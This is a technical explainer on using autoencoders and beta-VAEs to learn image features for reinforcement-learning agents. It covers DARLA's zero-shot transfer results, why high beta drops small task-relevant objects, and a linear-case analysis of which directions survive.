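# Learning the factors behind an image for reinforcement learning, and where autoencoder features fail

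## How an agent learns from images through an autoencoder

In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot's controller or a program that plays a video game) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many agents receive only camera images, each made up of thousands of numbers, most of which hardly matter for the task. A common remedy is to train an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. One compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the other reconstructs the image from that list. The agent then learns to act on the short list. Ideally, each number in the list represents one property of the scene, such as the position of an object or the colour of a wall. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) described the best-known agent built on this ideal, *DARLA* (short for "disentangled representation learning agent").

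Reconstructing an image well and acting well in the scene can require different information. An autoencoder compresses each image into a few numbers, which can encode the wallpaper but omit a ball that the agent needs to track.

### States, observations and rewards

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as positions, velocities, and whether a door is open. The agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $G_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives earlier rewards more weight.

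An agent with a camera receives an observation, the image at that time step, rather than the state $s$ itself. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model this with a function from states to observations, which usually loses some information about the state. For example, a still picture shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. To make up for this, agents stack the last few frames together or use a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward by feeding its own previous output back in.

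Learning from images takes far more experience than learning from the true state. In a car-racing game, for example, a small network can easily learn to drive when given angles, positions and velocities, as Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) point out in *World Models*. Their own agent received colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers per time step. From those numbers, an agent has to work out both what is on the screen and how to act. If it learns end to end, straight from pixels to actions, it must learn both from the reward alone, a single number per step that is often zero. Changing one thing in the scene, such as the background colour, also changes many pixels at once, and *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* explains that this can disrupt everything the agent computes from them.

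Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) grant in *Dream to Control* that with a large and varied dataset, features learned purely by predicting reward should suffice to solve a task. They argue for learning about the images too because datasets are finite and rewards sparse. Their agent, Dreamer, averaged 823 over 20 simulated control tasks after 5 million steps, while D4PG, the best agent without a learned model of the environment, needed 100 million steps to reach 786. The comparison gives an idea of how much experience can be saved, but it does not isolate the value of good image features, because part of the saving comes from Dreamer practising on its own predictions.

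### The autoencoder, the VAE and the beta-VAE

The encoder is a network that turns an observation $x$ into a latent code $z$, a short vector whose entries are called latents. The decoder turns $z$ back into an image $\hat{x}$. Training needs no labels. It adjusts both networks to lower the reconstruction loss, which in the simplest case is the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, summed over all pixels. Because the code is much smaller than the image (Ha and Schmidhuber went from 12,288 numbers to 32 in the racing game), it cannot hold everything, and training favors the information that most reduces the reconstruction loss.

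Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which adds noise to the code and puts a price on precision. For each latent the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the value passed to the decoder is $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a standard Gaussian. Since all the randomness sits in $\epsilon$, training can still work out how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would alter the result. The beta-VAE, which came later, has the same structure plus one extra number. Training maximises

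$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

and $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE.

The left-hand term measures how probable the actual image is under the decoder, given a code drawn from the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$. If the decoder outputs the mean of a Gaussian, this term is the negative squared pixel error, up to a scale and a constant. The scale depends on the variance assumed for each pixel, and *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) notes that this variance sets the balance between the two terms. Doubling the variance has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the pixel scaling.

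The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the encoder's output for this image with a fixed prior $p(z)$, in which every latent is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1. For one latent it works out to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log \sigma^2 - 1\right).$$

This is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. A latent that stays there for every image is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. To carry information, a latent needs means that differ between images, or a smaller spread, and both increase the KL term. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent as a noisy channel, with the average KL term as an upper limit on how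 much information about the image gets through. A latent remains informative after training only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than $\beta$ times its KL term.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, derived the factor $\beta$ from a constrained optimization problem, in which the network must redraw the images as well as possible while keeping the KL term below some limit. $\beta$ is the multiplier that enforces the limit. They set it to 5 for images of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They say the right value cannot be calculated in advance. It depends on the dataset and the network, so researchers tune it by eye or against some labelled data.

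Why would a heavier penalty do anything except blur the pictures? *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)\right] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between image and code, or how much information the code contains about the image. The other term compares $q(z)$, the distribution of codes pooled over all images, with the prior. The latents are independent in the prior, so shrinking this term pushes the learned latents towards independence, which is the aim of the beta-VAE. But $\beta$ multiplies both terms, so it also penalises information about the image, and a high $\beta$ removes detail.

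### Generative factors and disentanglement

The generative factors of a computer-drawn scene are the settings used to draw it. 3D Shapes, a standard test set, has six: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation. A latent code is disentangled if each latent, or small group of latents, changes with one factor and stays the same when the others change.

Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and a beta-VAE with $\beta = 150$ on images of a blurry white spot on a black background, where the only factors were the spot's horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread those two factors over four latents, and in places a small change to one latent made the redrawn spot jump. The beta-VAE used two latents, and a small change to either moved the spot a small distance.

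Latents can be independent without being disentangled, as the original beta-VAE paper notes. For example, a code could describe the spot by its coordinates along the two diagonals. These coordinates might be uncorrelated across the dataset, yet both would change whenever the spot moved left or right. Methods such as principal component analysis, which re-describes data along uncorrelated axes, often produce codes like this.

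The DARLA paper gives an example of how an agent can benefit from latents that each hold one factor. During training, oranges appear in blue rooms and apples in red rooms, and the agent has to pick up oranges and avoid apples. After training, the room colours are swapped. An agent that learned end to end will probably have latents for combinations, such as "an orange in a blue room is good", because those were enough for the training task. An orange in a red room then produces a code that its policy was not trained on. Higgins and colleagues argue that if one latent holds the fruit and another the room colour, a policy can use the fruit latent, ignore the room latent and keep working after the swap. Testing a trained policy in a changed environment with no further training is called zero-shot transfer, and DARLA beat versions of itself with entangled codes on most such tests.

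This argument makes two assumptions. First, the encoder must have seen fruit and rooms in other combinations, or it has no basis for separating them. DARLA met this condition by training the encoder on a separate set of scenes that showed every object in every room. Second, the policy must use the right latent. In the fruit example, room colour predicts reward exactly as well as fruit does, so a policy that reads only the room latent would earn full reward in training and then fail. A disentangled code makes the robust policy easy to learn, but something else, such as variety in the training task, must lead the agent to choose it.

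### Where the encoder gets its training

An encoder can enter an agent in three ways, and the differences matter for everything that can go wrong later.

In DARLA, the designers first collect images and fit the beta-VAE to them, then freeze the encoder while the agent learns its task. Because the encoder is frozen, the rewards of one task cannot distort the code, and other tasks can reuse it. But training on reward also cannot add any detail the encoder left out.

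In joint training, the reinforcement-learning loss and the reconstruction loss both update the encoder. The encoder can then learn to encode a detail it would otherwise neglect, if that detail helps the agent earn reward. It can also learn the fruit-and-room shortcut, since that too raises reward during training.

The remaining option is to train the encoder inside a world model, a learned model that predicts future latent codes and rewards from actions. The policy can then train on predicted sequences without interacting with the real environment. The original Dreamer keeps the world model fixed while the policy trains on these sequences, so the encoder learns about the task through reward prediction and not through the policy.

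Dreamer's loss shows what the encoder has to satisfy in such a system. Write $z_t$ for the latent code at time $t$, which here also carries a memory of earlier steps, and $o_t$ and $r_t$ for the observation and the reward. Hafner and colleagues maximise, summed over time,

$$\ln q(o_t|z_t) + \ln q(r_t|z_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z_t|z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\|\,q(z_t|z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\right).$$

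The decoder must be able to reconstruct the image from the code, and another small network must be able to predict the reward from it. The KL term compares the code computed using the current image with the code predicted without it, so this prediction replaces the VAE's fixed prior. The decoder only provides a training signal, and the agent acts without reconstructing images. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also predicts whether the episode continues. It splits the KL term into two parts, one with weight 1 that moves the prediction towards the code and one with weight 0.1 that moves the code towards the prediction. All these versions keep the image term, which adds up errors over thousands of pixel values, while the reward term concerns one number. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) argue that large, irrelevant regions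 such as the background therefore dominate what the encoder learns.

A contrastive loss trains the encoder to match related observations and tell unrelated ones apart, without reconstructing the image. The version that Hafner and colleagues tried replaces Dreamer's image term with $\ln q(z_t|o_t) - \ln \sum_{o'} q(z_t|o')$, where $o'$ runs over the images in the current training batch. The first term is high when the code is easy to predict from its own image. The subtracted term is high when the code would fit the other images just as well, and it prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code. Other contrastive methods match two altered copies of one image, such as copies shifted by a few pixels, and Morihira and colleagues warn that such shifts can push a small object out of view. A contrastive loss doesn't depend directly on pixel area, but it doesn't depend directly on the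 task either. Anything that distinguishes one image from the next helps with the matching, including distractors, which are variations in the image that have no bearing on what the agent should do. Contrastive losses belong to a wider family of decoder-free methods, and the choice between these and the decoder is still unsettled. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) runs DreamerV3 with its decoder alongside two decoder-free variants in the same framework.

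### Brick walls and road tiles

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* illustrates both failures well because its parts are trained separately. The paper describes agents for two games. In Car Racing, seen from above, the agent drives round a randomly generated track and earns reward for visiting as many road tiles as it can in the least time. In the Doom task, it dodges fireballs that monsters throw from across a room, and its score is the number of time steps it survives. For each game, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a VAE on the frames, with 32 latents for Car Racing and 64 for Doom. A recurrent network then learned to predict the next frame's code. Despite the paper's title, the encoder was of the frozen kind, trained before the other parts. In Car Racing, only the controller, a linear rule with 867 parameters, used the reward.

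Ha and Schmidhuber report that the VAE reproduced "unimportant detailed brick tile patterns on the side walls" in Doom, but in Car Racing it "failed to reproduce task-relevant tiles on the road", which the agent earned reward for visiting. They attribute this to the fact that unsupervised learning is, by definition, done without information about what will be useful for the task.

The tiles and the bricks involved two separate encoders, each trained on a different game, so the bricks did not crowd out the tiles, as people sometimes suggest. The Doom VAE is a closer example of one encoder keeping irrelevant detail while losing something important. It reproduced the brickwork, but Ha and Schmidhuber mention elsewhere in the paper that it did not always get the number of fireball-throwing monsters right.

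It is less clear that these errors hurt the agents' performance. The racing agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 that counts as solving the game, and Ha and Schmidhuber believed theirs was the first agent to do so. When they gave the controller only the current frame's code, the agent scored 632, or 788 with an extra layer. The rise to 906 came from adding the recurrent network's memory, and that network received image information only through the same VAE's codes. The missing tiles therefore do not seem to be the main reason the weaker versions scored lower. The Doom agent survived about 1,090 steps on average, against a target of 750, even though its VAE's reconstructions showed the wrong number of monsters.

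The evidence for what the encoders dropped is also indirect, because it consists of the decoder's pictures, and a decoder may fail to draw something that the code does contain, at least roughly. A more direct test is to train a probe, a small predictor, on the frozen code and check whether it can recover a particular quantity, such as the distance to the next road tile. Ha and Schmidhuber mention the bricks and tiles in a few sentences, as a limitation they noticed rather than the result of an experiment.

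World Models suggests training the VAE together with a reward predictor, which might teach the VAE to concentrate on the parts of the image that matter for the task. The paper adds that the VAE might then need retraining before it could be reused for a new task. Dreamer took roughly this approach the following year, and kept the decoder.

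## DARLA: an agent that learns to see before it learns to act

Higgins and colleagues built DARLA to transfer a policy from one environment to another with no further training. They expected this to work because of a formal claim about what two environments can have in common, of which the oranges and apples are one example.

### The formal claim

Suppose that one set of generative factors, such as object type, position and wall colour, describes every environment the agent will meet. Let $c$ be a complete list of factor values. A renderer, $\mathrm{Sim}$, turns $c$ into an observation. In the source environment, where the agent trains, $c$ follows a distribution $G_S$. In the target environment, where researchers test the agent, it follows another distribution, $G_T$. Both environments allow the same actions, with similar effects and rewards, but they differ in which factor values occur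 and in what combinations.

Now suppose that an encoder $f$ recovers the factors from any image, so that $f(\mathrm{Sim}(c)) \approx c$. A policy $\pi$ that acts on the code then in effect acts on the factors:

$$\pi(a \mid f(\mathrm{Sim}(c))) \approx \pi(a \mid c).$$

The right-hand side is the same function whether $c$ came from $G_S$ or from $G_T$. An encoder trained end to end on reward has no such guarantee, because its training does not constrain the codes it gives to target images.

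Higgins and colleagues conclude that the source policy will generalise "to all target domains", but the equation shows only that the policy receives a correct description of the target scene. The policy may still respond badly to a description that never came up in training, depending on how the policy network generalises. When only the combinations of factor values are new, each latent still stays within its training range, which is the main reason to expect a factorised code to help.

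The three tests in the paper fit this argument to different degrees. In the 3D game DeepMind Lab, the target scenes combine familiar objects and familiar rooms in a new way. In a simulated robot-arm task, the target scenes have colours and camera angles outside the training range, so the encoder has to extrapolate. In the last test, the factors keep their training distribution, but the images come from a real camera instead of a simulator, and the argument gives no reason to expect an encoder fitted to simulated images to still recover the factors. The distinction matters in practice. *Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning* (Caudéran, Boeshertz and colleagues, 2023) reused DARLA's method, and transfer was perfect for a new combination of colours, partial for a new background colour, and no better than random play on new Super Mario levels.

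### Learning to see, learning to act, transfer

In the DeepMind Lab task, the agent has 60 seconds to collect objects scattered at random around a room with green or pink walls. The room holds equal numbers of two types of object, either hats and cans or cakes and balloons. Cans and balloons earn +1, and hats and cakes earn -1. In the source environment, hats and cans appear only in the green room, while cakes and balloons appear in both. The target environment has hats and cans in the pink room.

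This test is easier than the fruit example because every room holds as many good objects as bad ones. Wall colour doesn't predict reward, so the policy can't use it as a shortcut. The test is whether a can in front of a pink wall still produces a code that the policy treats as a can.

For the first stage, learning to see, Higgins and colleagues collected 84-by-84-pixel frames without rewards. They used a simple agent that avoided walls, because close-ups of walls otherwise dominated the data. The frames showed every type of object in both rooms, though never hats and cans together in the pink one. The encoder had four convolutional layers, which scan an image with small learned filters, then a layer of 256 units, then 64 outputs that gave a mean and a spread for each of 32 latents. The decoder had the same layers in reverse.

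In the second stage, learning to act, they froze the encoder and trained a policy on its codes in the source environment. They used three reinforcement-learning algorithms to check that the result did not depend on any one of them. DQN (deep Q-network) learns from stored experience to estimate the return of each action. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of the agent in parallel and learns from their latest experience. Episodic Control keeps a table of the best return that followed each action in each situation, and estimates returns in a new situation from the most similar situations in the table. The DQN version encoded the last four frames separately, joined the codes, and passed them through two layers of 512 units to score eight possible actions.

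The third stage is the transfer test itself, in which neither the encoder nor the policy changes.

The robot was a Jaco arm with nine joints, filmed by a colour camera and simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The task was to bring the hand close to an object on a table. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and each step gave a reward of at most 1. The maximum score was therefore 150 in theory, but lower in practice because the arm started high above the table. Higgins and colleagues trained the encoder on 4 million simulated frames of 64 by 64 pixels, varying the camera position and angle, table colour and object colour between episodes.

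In ordinary recordings, an arm that reaches competently ends up next to the object, so the hand's position would predict the object's position. For this dataset, they had the arm reach for phantom objects in random places while the visible object lay somewhere else, which made the two positions independent.

The simulation-to-simulation test used camera placements that barely overlapped with the training ones, object colours held out of training, and a little image noise. The real test used the physical arm, with camera placements and colours that followed the training distributions. But the real scene had shadows, glossy reflections and several light sources, none of which the simulator modelled.

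The most important comparison is between DARLA and an entangled version that had the same layers and training images and differed only in $\beta$. For the arm, Higgins and colleagues set $\beta$ to 175 for DARLA and 1 for the entangled version, which makes the latter an ordinary VAE. In DeepMind Lab, they used 1 for DARLA and 0.1 for the entangled version. These values are on a different scale because they had to change the reconstruction loss there.

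### How the objects vanished and came back

In DeepMind Lab, Higgins and colleagues found that an ordinary beta-VAE, at values of $\beta$ high enough to separate the factors, reconstructed the rooms without the objects. They had warned that a high $\beta$ can discard crucial information, particularly when that information takes up a small share of the pixels.

The cause is the trade-off between reconstruction error and the KL term, under which a latent stays in use only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the weighted KL term. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, and a hat that fills an 8 by 8 patch covers 64 of them, less than 1%. Leaving out the hat raises the error only in that patch, while a wrong wall colour raises it over much of the frame. As $\beta$ increases, the latents that describe small objects are therefore among the first to drop out. This is the wrong order for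 the agent, because the hat lowers its score by a point and the wall colour doesn't affect reward.

Burgess and colleagues measured such an order directly. They used dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background that vary in position, scale, shape and rotation. They gave a model the true factors and let it learn how precisely to transmit each one, while they slowly raised the total information it could transmit from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model transmitted only position. The reconstructions had the right scale at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8. Position comes first because a shape drawn even a few pixels out of place overlaps badly with the original. The 7.3-nat version would not help a policy tell one shape from another, even though it locates every shape.

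Lowering $\beta$ would have brought the objects back but re-entangled the factors. Higgins and colleagues changed what counts as an error instead. They first trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to repair damaged images. They blanked out a random rectangle in each frame and trained the network to output the original frame, passing everything through a bottleneck of 100 units. Then they froze this network and used it to compare images. In place of the pixel term, the beta-VAE now maximised

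$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\,\lVert J(\hat{x}) - J(x)\rVert_2^2\,\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

where $J$ gives the activations of the denoising network's last deconvolutional layer, one of the layers that expand the bottleneck back towards a full image. The beta-VAE still draws an image $\hat{x}$. The loss then passes both $\hat{x}$ and the original $x$ through $J$ and penalises the squared distance between the results.

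With this loss the encoder represented the objects again. When Higgins and colleagues changed one latent at a time and redrew the scene, some latents altered the room's colours or geometry and others altered an object's type, size or rotation. Because the first term of the loss is no longer a log-likelihood of the image, $\beta = 1$ does not give an ordinary VAE here. $\beta$ only sets the weight of the KL term, measured in nats, relative to the feature error, so the 1 used in DeepMind Lab cannot be compared with the 175 used for the arm.

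The paper reports that this choice of features worked best in practice, but has no experiment that isolates the reason. The denoising network also learned from pixel errors, but it probably keeps the hats because its bottleneck has no noise and no KL penalty, so it can encode a small object without being penalized. A missing hat can then change the resulting features more than its pixel count would suggest. However, $J$ passes every image through the 100-unit bottleneck, so if the denoising network drops an object, $J(x)$ contains no trace of that object and the loss cannot train the beta-VAE to draw it.

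Before DARLA, *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) had replaced a VAE's pixel loss with one that compares images by their features in the hidden layers of a pretrained image network. DARLA needs no outside network, because its denoising autoencoder learns from the same unlabelled frames as the encoder. *Subitizing with Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which is about judging at a glance how many things a picture contains, describes the same trouble with objects. It reports that a plain VAE had difficulty redrawing several salient objects at once, and that a feature loss helped.

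Later work also supports the use of denoising. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) describes two autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on both training images and new ones. A linear classifier could recognise the pictures much better from the codes of the one trained with an added classification loss. The paper concludes that reconstruction needs a further signal to favour the features that tell things apart, and argues that denoising can supply one. Its evidence comes from classifying photographs rather than from agents.

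The DARLA results include no agent that learned DeepMind Lab from the pixel-trained encoder, so they don't show how much the objects missing from the decoder's reconstructions would have lowered the agent's score, or whether the code still held some information about those objects.

### The scores

Higgins and colleagues report the average reward per episode in the target environments. The end-to-end column shows results for the standard version of each algorithm, trained only from pixels and reward.

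| Test | DARLA | DARLA, entangled encoder | DARLA, denoising encoder | DARLA, fine-tuned encoder | End-to-end | UNREAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, DQN | 10.25 ± 5.46 | 3.45 ± 4.47 | 7.83 ± 4.47 | 13.36 ± 5.8 | 1.86 ± 3.91 | – |
| DeepMind Lab, A3C | 19.7 ± 5.43 | 15.66 ± 5.19 | 6.74 ± 2.81 | 1.4 ± 2.16 | 5.32 ± 3.36 | 4.13 ± 3.95 |
| DeepMind Lab, Episodic Control | 11.41 ± 3.52 | 5.69 ± 3.73 | 5.59 ± 3.37 | – | −0.41 ± 4.21 | – |
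| Arm, simulation to simulation (A3C) | 100.85 ± 2.92 | 84.77 ± 4.42 | 85.15 ± 7.43 | 86.59 ± 5.53 | 97.64 ± 9.02 | – |
| Arm, simulation to real (A3C) | 108.2 ± 5.97 | 59.99 ± 15.05 | 100.72 ± 4.7 | 99.25 ± 2.3 | 94.56 ± 3.55 | – |

DARLA has the highest average in four of the five tests and outperforms its entangled counterpart in all five. The paper reports p < 0.01 for the differences between DARLA and the other agents, based on 60 to 150 measurements each.

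DARLA's median improvement over the end-to-end agents is 270.3%, which the paper's conclusion also calls a 2.7-fold improvement. This median is the A3C gain in DeepMind Lab, calculated from the table as (19.7 − 5.32)/5.32, and it means a score 3.7 times the baseline. The gains on the arm were 3% in simulation and 14% in reality. The DQN gain was 451%, but its baseline was close to zero. A percentage gain makes no sense for Episodic Control because its baseline was negative. The median describes these results less well than saying that the gains were large in DeepMind Lab and small on the arm.

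The gains on the arm may be small because the end-to-end agent was already robust, having also trained with a new camera placement, table colour and object colour in every episode. It outscored the entangled and denoising versions in the simulated test. The result on the physical arm is still impressive for 2017. DARLA's policy, trained only in simulation, scored 108.2 there, while the entangled version fell to 59.99.

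In DeepMind Lab, part of DARLA's gain over the end-to-end agents came from extra images. Its encoder had trained on frames showing hats and cans in pink rooms, while the end-to-end agents received none before the test. The entangled twin had the same extra images as DARLA, so its scores show how much the images help without disentanglement. With A3C, the twin closed 72% of the gap between the end-to-end agent and DARLA. With Episodic Control it closed about half, and with DQN only 19%. The higher $\beta$ accounts for the rest of the gap, about 4 of DARLA's 19.7 points with A3C.

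The same problem weakens the comparison with UNREAL. UNREAL is an A3C agent with extra learning tasks, such as predicting the next reward and learning to change the pixels in a given part of the image. It scored slightly below plain A3C, which Higgins and colleagues take as evidence that unsupervised data does not help by itself. But UNREAL's extra tasks used only frames from the source environment, with no hats or cans in pink rooms, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it could have done with DARLA's data.

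Freezing DARLA's encoder helped transfer with A3C but hurt it with DQN, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. When Higgins and colleagues let the reward update the encoder during the second stage, A3C's transfer score in DeepMind Lab fell from 19.7 to 1.4, below even the end-to-end agent's. The arm scores fell too. The researchers interpret this as overfitting, in which A3C reshapes the code to suit the source task despite a good starting point. With DQN, however, the same change raised the score from 10.25 to 13.36, the best of any DQN agent. They suggest this may be because A3C learns from what its current policy is doing and DQN from stored experience, but they leave the effect for future work.

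Freezing the encoder also lowered DARLA's scores on the source task. In DeepMind Lab, its training scores ended up roughly 20% below those of DQN and A3C agents that could adjust their encoders. Higgins and colleagues consider the better transfer worth the lower scores.

### What else could explain the gap

DARLA and its entangled twin differ in $\beta$, which both disentangles the code and limits how much information it holds. DARLA used only 8 of its 32 latents to encode the image on the arm and 20 in DeepMind Lab, while the twin used all 32 in both. Higgins and colleagues find DARLA's success "particularly surprising" because its code holds less information about the observation. But holding less information could equally explain the success. Such a code has less room for incidental details of the training images, and a policy cannot come to depend on a detail that the code leaves out.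 Images from the real arm differ from the simulated ones in many small ways, so this might account for much of the difference there between 108.2 and 59.99.

Rotating DARLA's trained code would be a simple control to help separate the two explanations. Each number would become a fixed mixture of all the latents, so the code would keep the same information, but no number would follow a single factor. If a policy trained on the rotated code transferred just as well, the limited capacity or some other property that survives rotation would explain the transfer. The paper has no such experiment. The denoising encoder is not a substitute for this control, because it has no noise or KL penalty and used all 32 latents.

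Higgins and colleagues went beyond the two-way comparison by training a series of DARLA agents with different values of $\beta$ in DeepMind Lab, using Episodic Control. They gave each encoder a disentanglement score, which had a correlation of 0.6 with the transfer reward. In a linear relationship, the score would account for 36% of the variation in reward.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because of how they computed the score. They trained a linear classifier to read the room and the object type from the code, using only some of the room and object combinations, and tested it on the others. That is itself a transfer test, with a classifier in place of a policy, and two tests of the same skill on the same encoders ought to correlate. They would also correlate if some encoders lost the objects, since both the classifier and the agent would then fail, and $\beta$ controls whether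 the objects are lost. The score cannot detect a rotation, because a linear classifier can undo one. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that it measures disentangling only "up to linearity", and report that it agreed well with their visual judgement. Of the three encoders they picture, the entangled one scored 0.065, the middling one 0.196 and the disentangled one 0.457.

Episodic Control has no policy network that could learn to ignore the room. It compares situations by the distance between their codes, and every latent contributes to that distance. A code with fewer active latents may give it better neighbours for that reason alone, so the correlation might look different with DQN or A3C, for which the paper does not report one.

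The table also gives only the target scores, so it doesn't show how much each agent's score dropped from source to target. DARLA learned the source task faster than the entangled and denoising versions and reached a higher final score, so some of its lead in the target environment may have existed before the transfer. Comparing the drops would measure transfer by itself.

### Choosing the encoder and arranging the data

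In DeepMind Lab, Higgins and colleagues judged by eye which encoder was disentangled. They grouped the trained models by the number of latents that carried information, encoded a few images, and moved one latent at a time across its range while holding the others fixed. A latent counted as a success if only one aspect of the redrawn image changed, such as the wall colour. This procedure does not use the transfer scores, so it does not bias the transfer test, but it does need a person who knows what the factors are and can recognise them in an image.

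The choice matters because training results vary so much. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that a lucky run with bad settings can easily beat an unlucky run with the best ones. Settings that worked on one dataset beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, and the training losses hardly correlated with disentanglement. Someone who copies DARLA's $\beta$ of 175 may therefore still get an entangled code, and would have to inspect it to find out.

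In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019), Duan, Matthey and colleagues, some of whom had worked on DARLA, proposed a way to choose an encoder without the inspection. They described model selection without labels as impossible with existing measures. Their method trains many encoders from different random starting points and checks how well the latents of one match those of another, one to one. It assumes that disentangled codes for the same data tend to resemble each other, while entangled codes differ from run to run. Across 5,400 models, it ranked encoders about as well as measures that use labels, and the ranking correlated with performance on a reinforcement-learning task. The method appeared too late for DARLA to use, and it requires training many encoders to choose one.

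Higgins and colleagues arranged the training images so that no factor would predict another, and they state explicitly that the encoder needs this. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) explains why correlated factors are a problem. A VAE's prior treats its latents as independent. If large objects nearly always appear from one viewing angle, a model with one latent for size and another for angle would give too much probability to images of large objects at other angles, which almost never occur. An entangled code therefore fits the data better. The paper proves that when the true factors are correlated but the prior treats the latents as independent, a model that matches the data perfectly must be entangled.

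They also trained 4,260 models to test the theory, and the results agreed with it. In one test, they correlated object size with viewing angle in the 3D Shapes images, and even the most disentangled of 180 models had two latents that each mixed the two factors.

An agent that gathers its own images will meet such correlations constantly, and will create more of them as it improves. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent whose position becomes correlated with the goal's position as it learns to reach the goal. The phantom objects were meant to prevent this kind of correlation. They point out that DARLA assumes independent factors and so cannot separate correlated ones. Their alternative requires only that the latents be independent given the previous time step. *From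 Pixels to Factors* (2025) looks for variables that the agent can control independently of one another. Higgins and colleagues could arrange their data because they had built the scenes and knew before training which factors the encoder should find.

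## What an autoencoder keeps and drops: the linear case

At high $\beta$, DARLA's reconstructions lost small objects but kept the walls. Nobody can calculate in advance how large an object must be for a deep network to keep it. But a short formula gives that size for a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply their inputs by a matrix. The formula also explains why such an autoencoder can keep irrelevant details and drop decisive ones.

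### Keeping the directions of greatest variance

We treat an image as a list of pixel values with the average image subtracted. A direction is a pattern of pixel changes, such as every wall pixel brightening by the same amount, scaled so that the squares of its entries sum to 1. Each image contains some amount of this pattern, and the direction's variance $v$ is the variance of that amount across the dataset. If $m$ pixels always change together by the same amount, each with variance $p$, their shared direction has variance $mp$. A faint change over a large area can therefore have more variance than a strong change over a small one.

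Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data has the greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the principal components.

A plain linear autoencoder with $k$ latents can only output combinations of $k$ directions. At best, it reproduces the part of each image that lies along those directions, and its average squared error equals the variance of the rest. The total variance is fixed, so the error is lowest when the $k$ directions capture the most variance, as the first $k$ principal components do.

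Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, recount this well-known result and point out that the reconstructed images stay the same if the encoder rotates the latents and the decoder undoes the rotation. The reconstruction loss therefore determines which $k$ directions the autoencoder keeps, but not how it divides them among the latents.

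### The threshold in a linear beta-VAE

A beta-VAE also charges for information, so it may leave a direction out even when it has latents to spare. Write $s^2$ for the noise variance that the decoder assumes for each pixel, and suppose that it is fixed before training. The quickest way to find what survives is through rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, which gives the least information needed to describe data to a given accuracy. For a Gaussian quantity of variance $v$, a description with mean squared error $d$ needs at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(v/d)$ nats, as long as $d$ is below $v$. The part of the beta-VAE's loss that depends on this direction is then

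$$L(d) = \frac{d}{2s^2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{v}{d}.$$

The first term is the squared error as it appears in the Gaussian log-likelihood, and the second is $\beta$ times the information. The slope of $L$ is

$$\frac{1}{2s^2} - \frac{\beta}{2d},$$

which is zero at $d = \beta s^2$. If $v$ is larger than $\beta s^2$, the best choice is to describe the direction until its error has fallen to $\beta s^2$. If $v$ is smaller, the slope is negative all the way up to $d = v$, so any information about the direction costs more than it saves. The result is

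$$\text{bits for a direction} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\dfrac{v}{\beta s^2} & \text{if } v > \beta s^2,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

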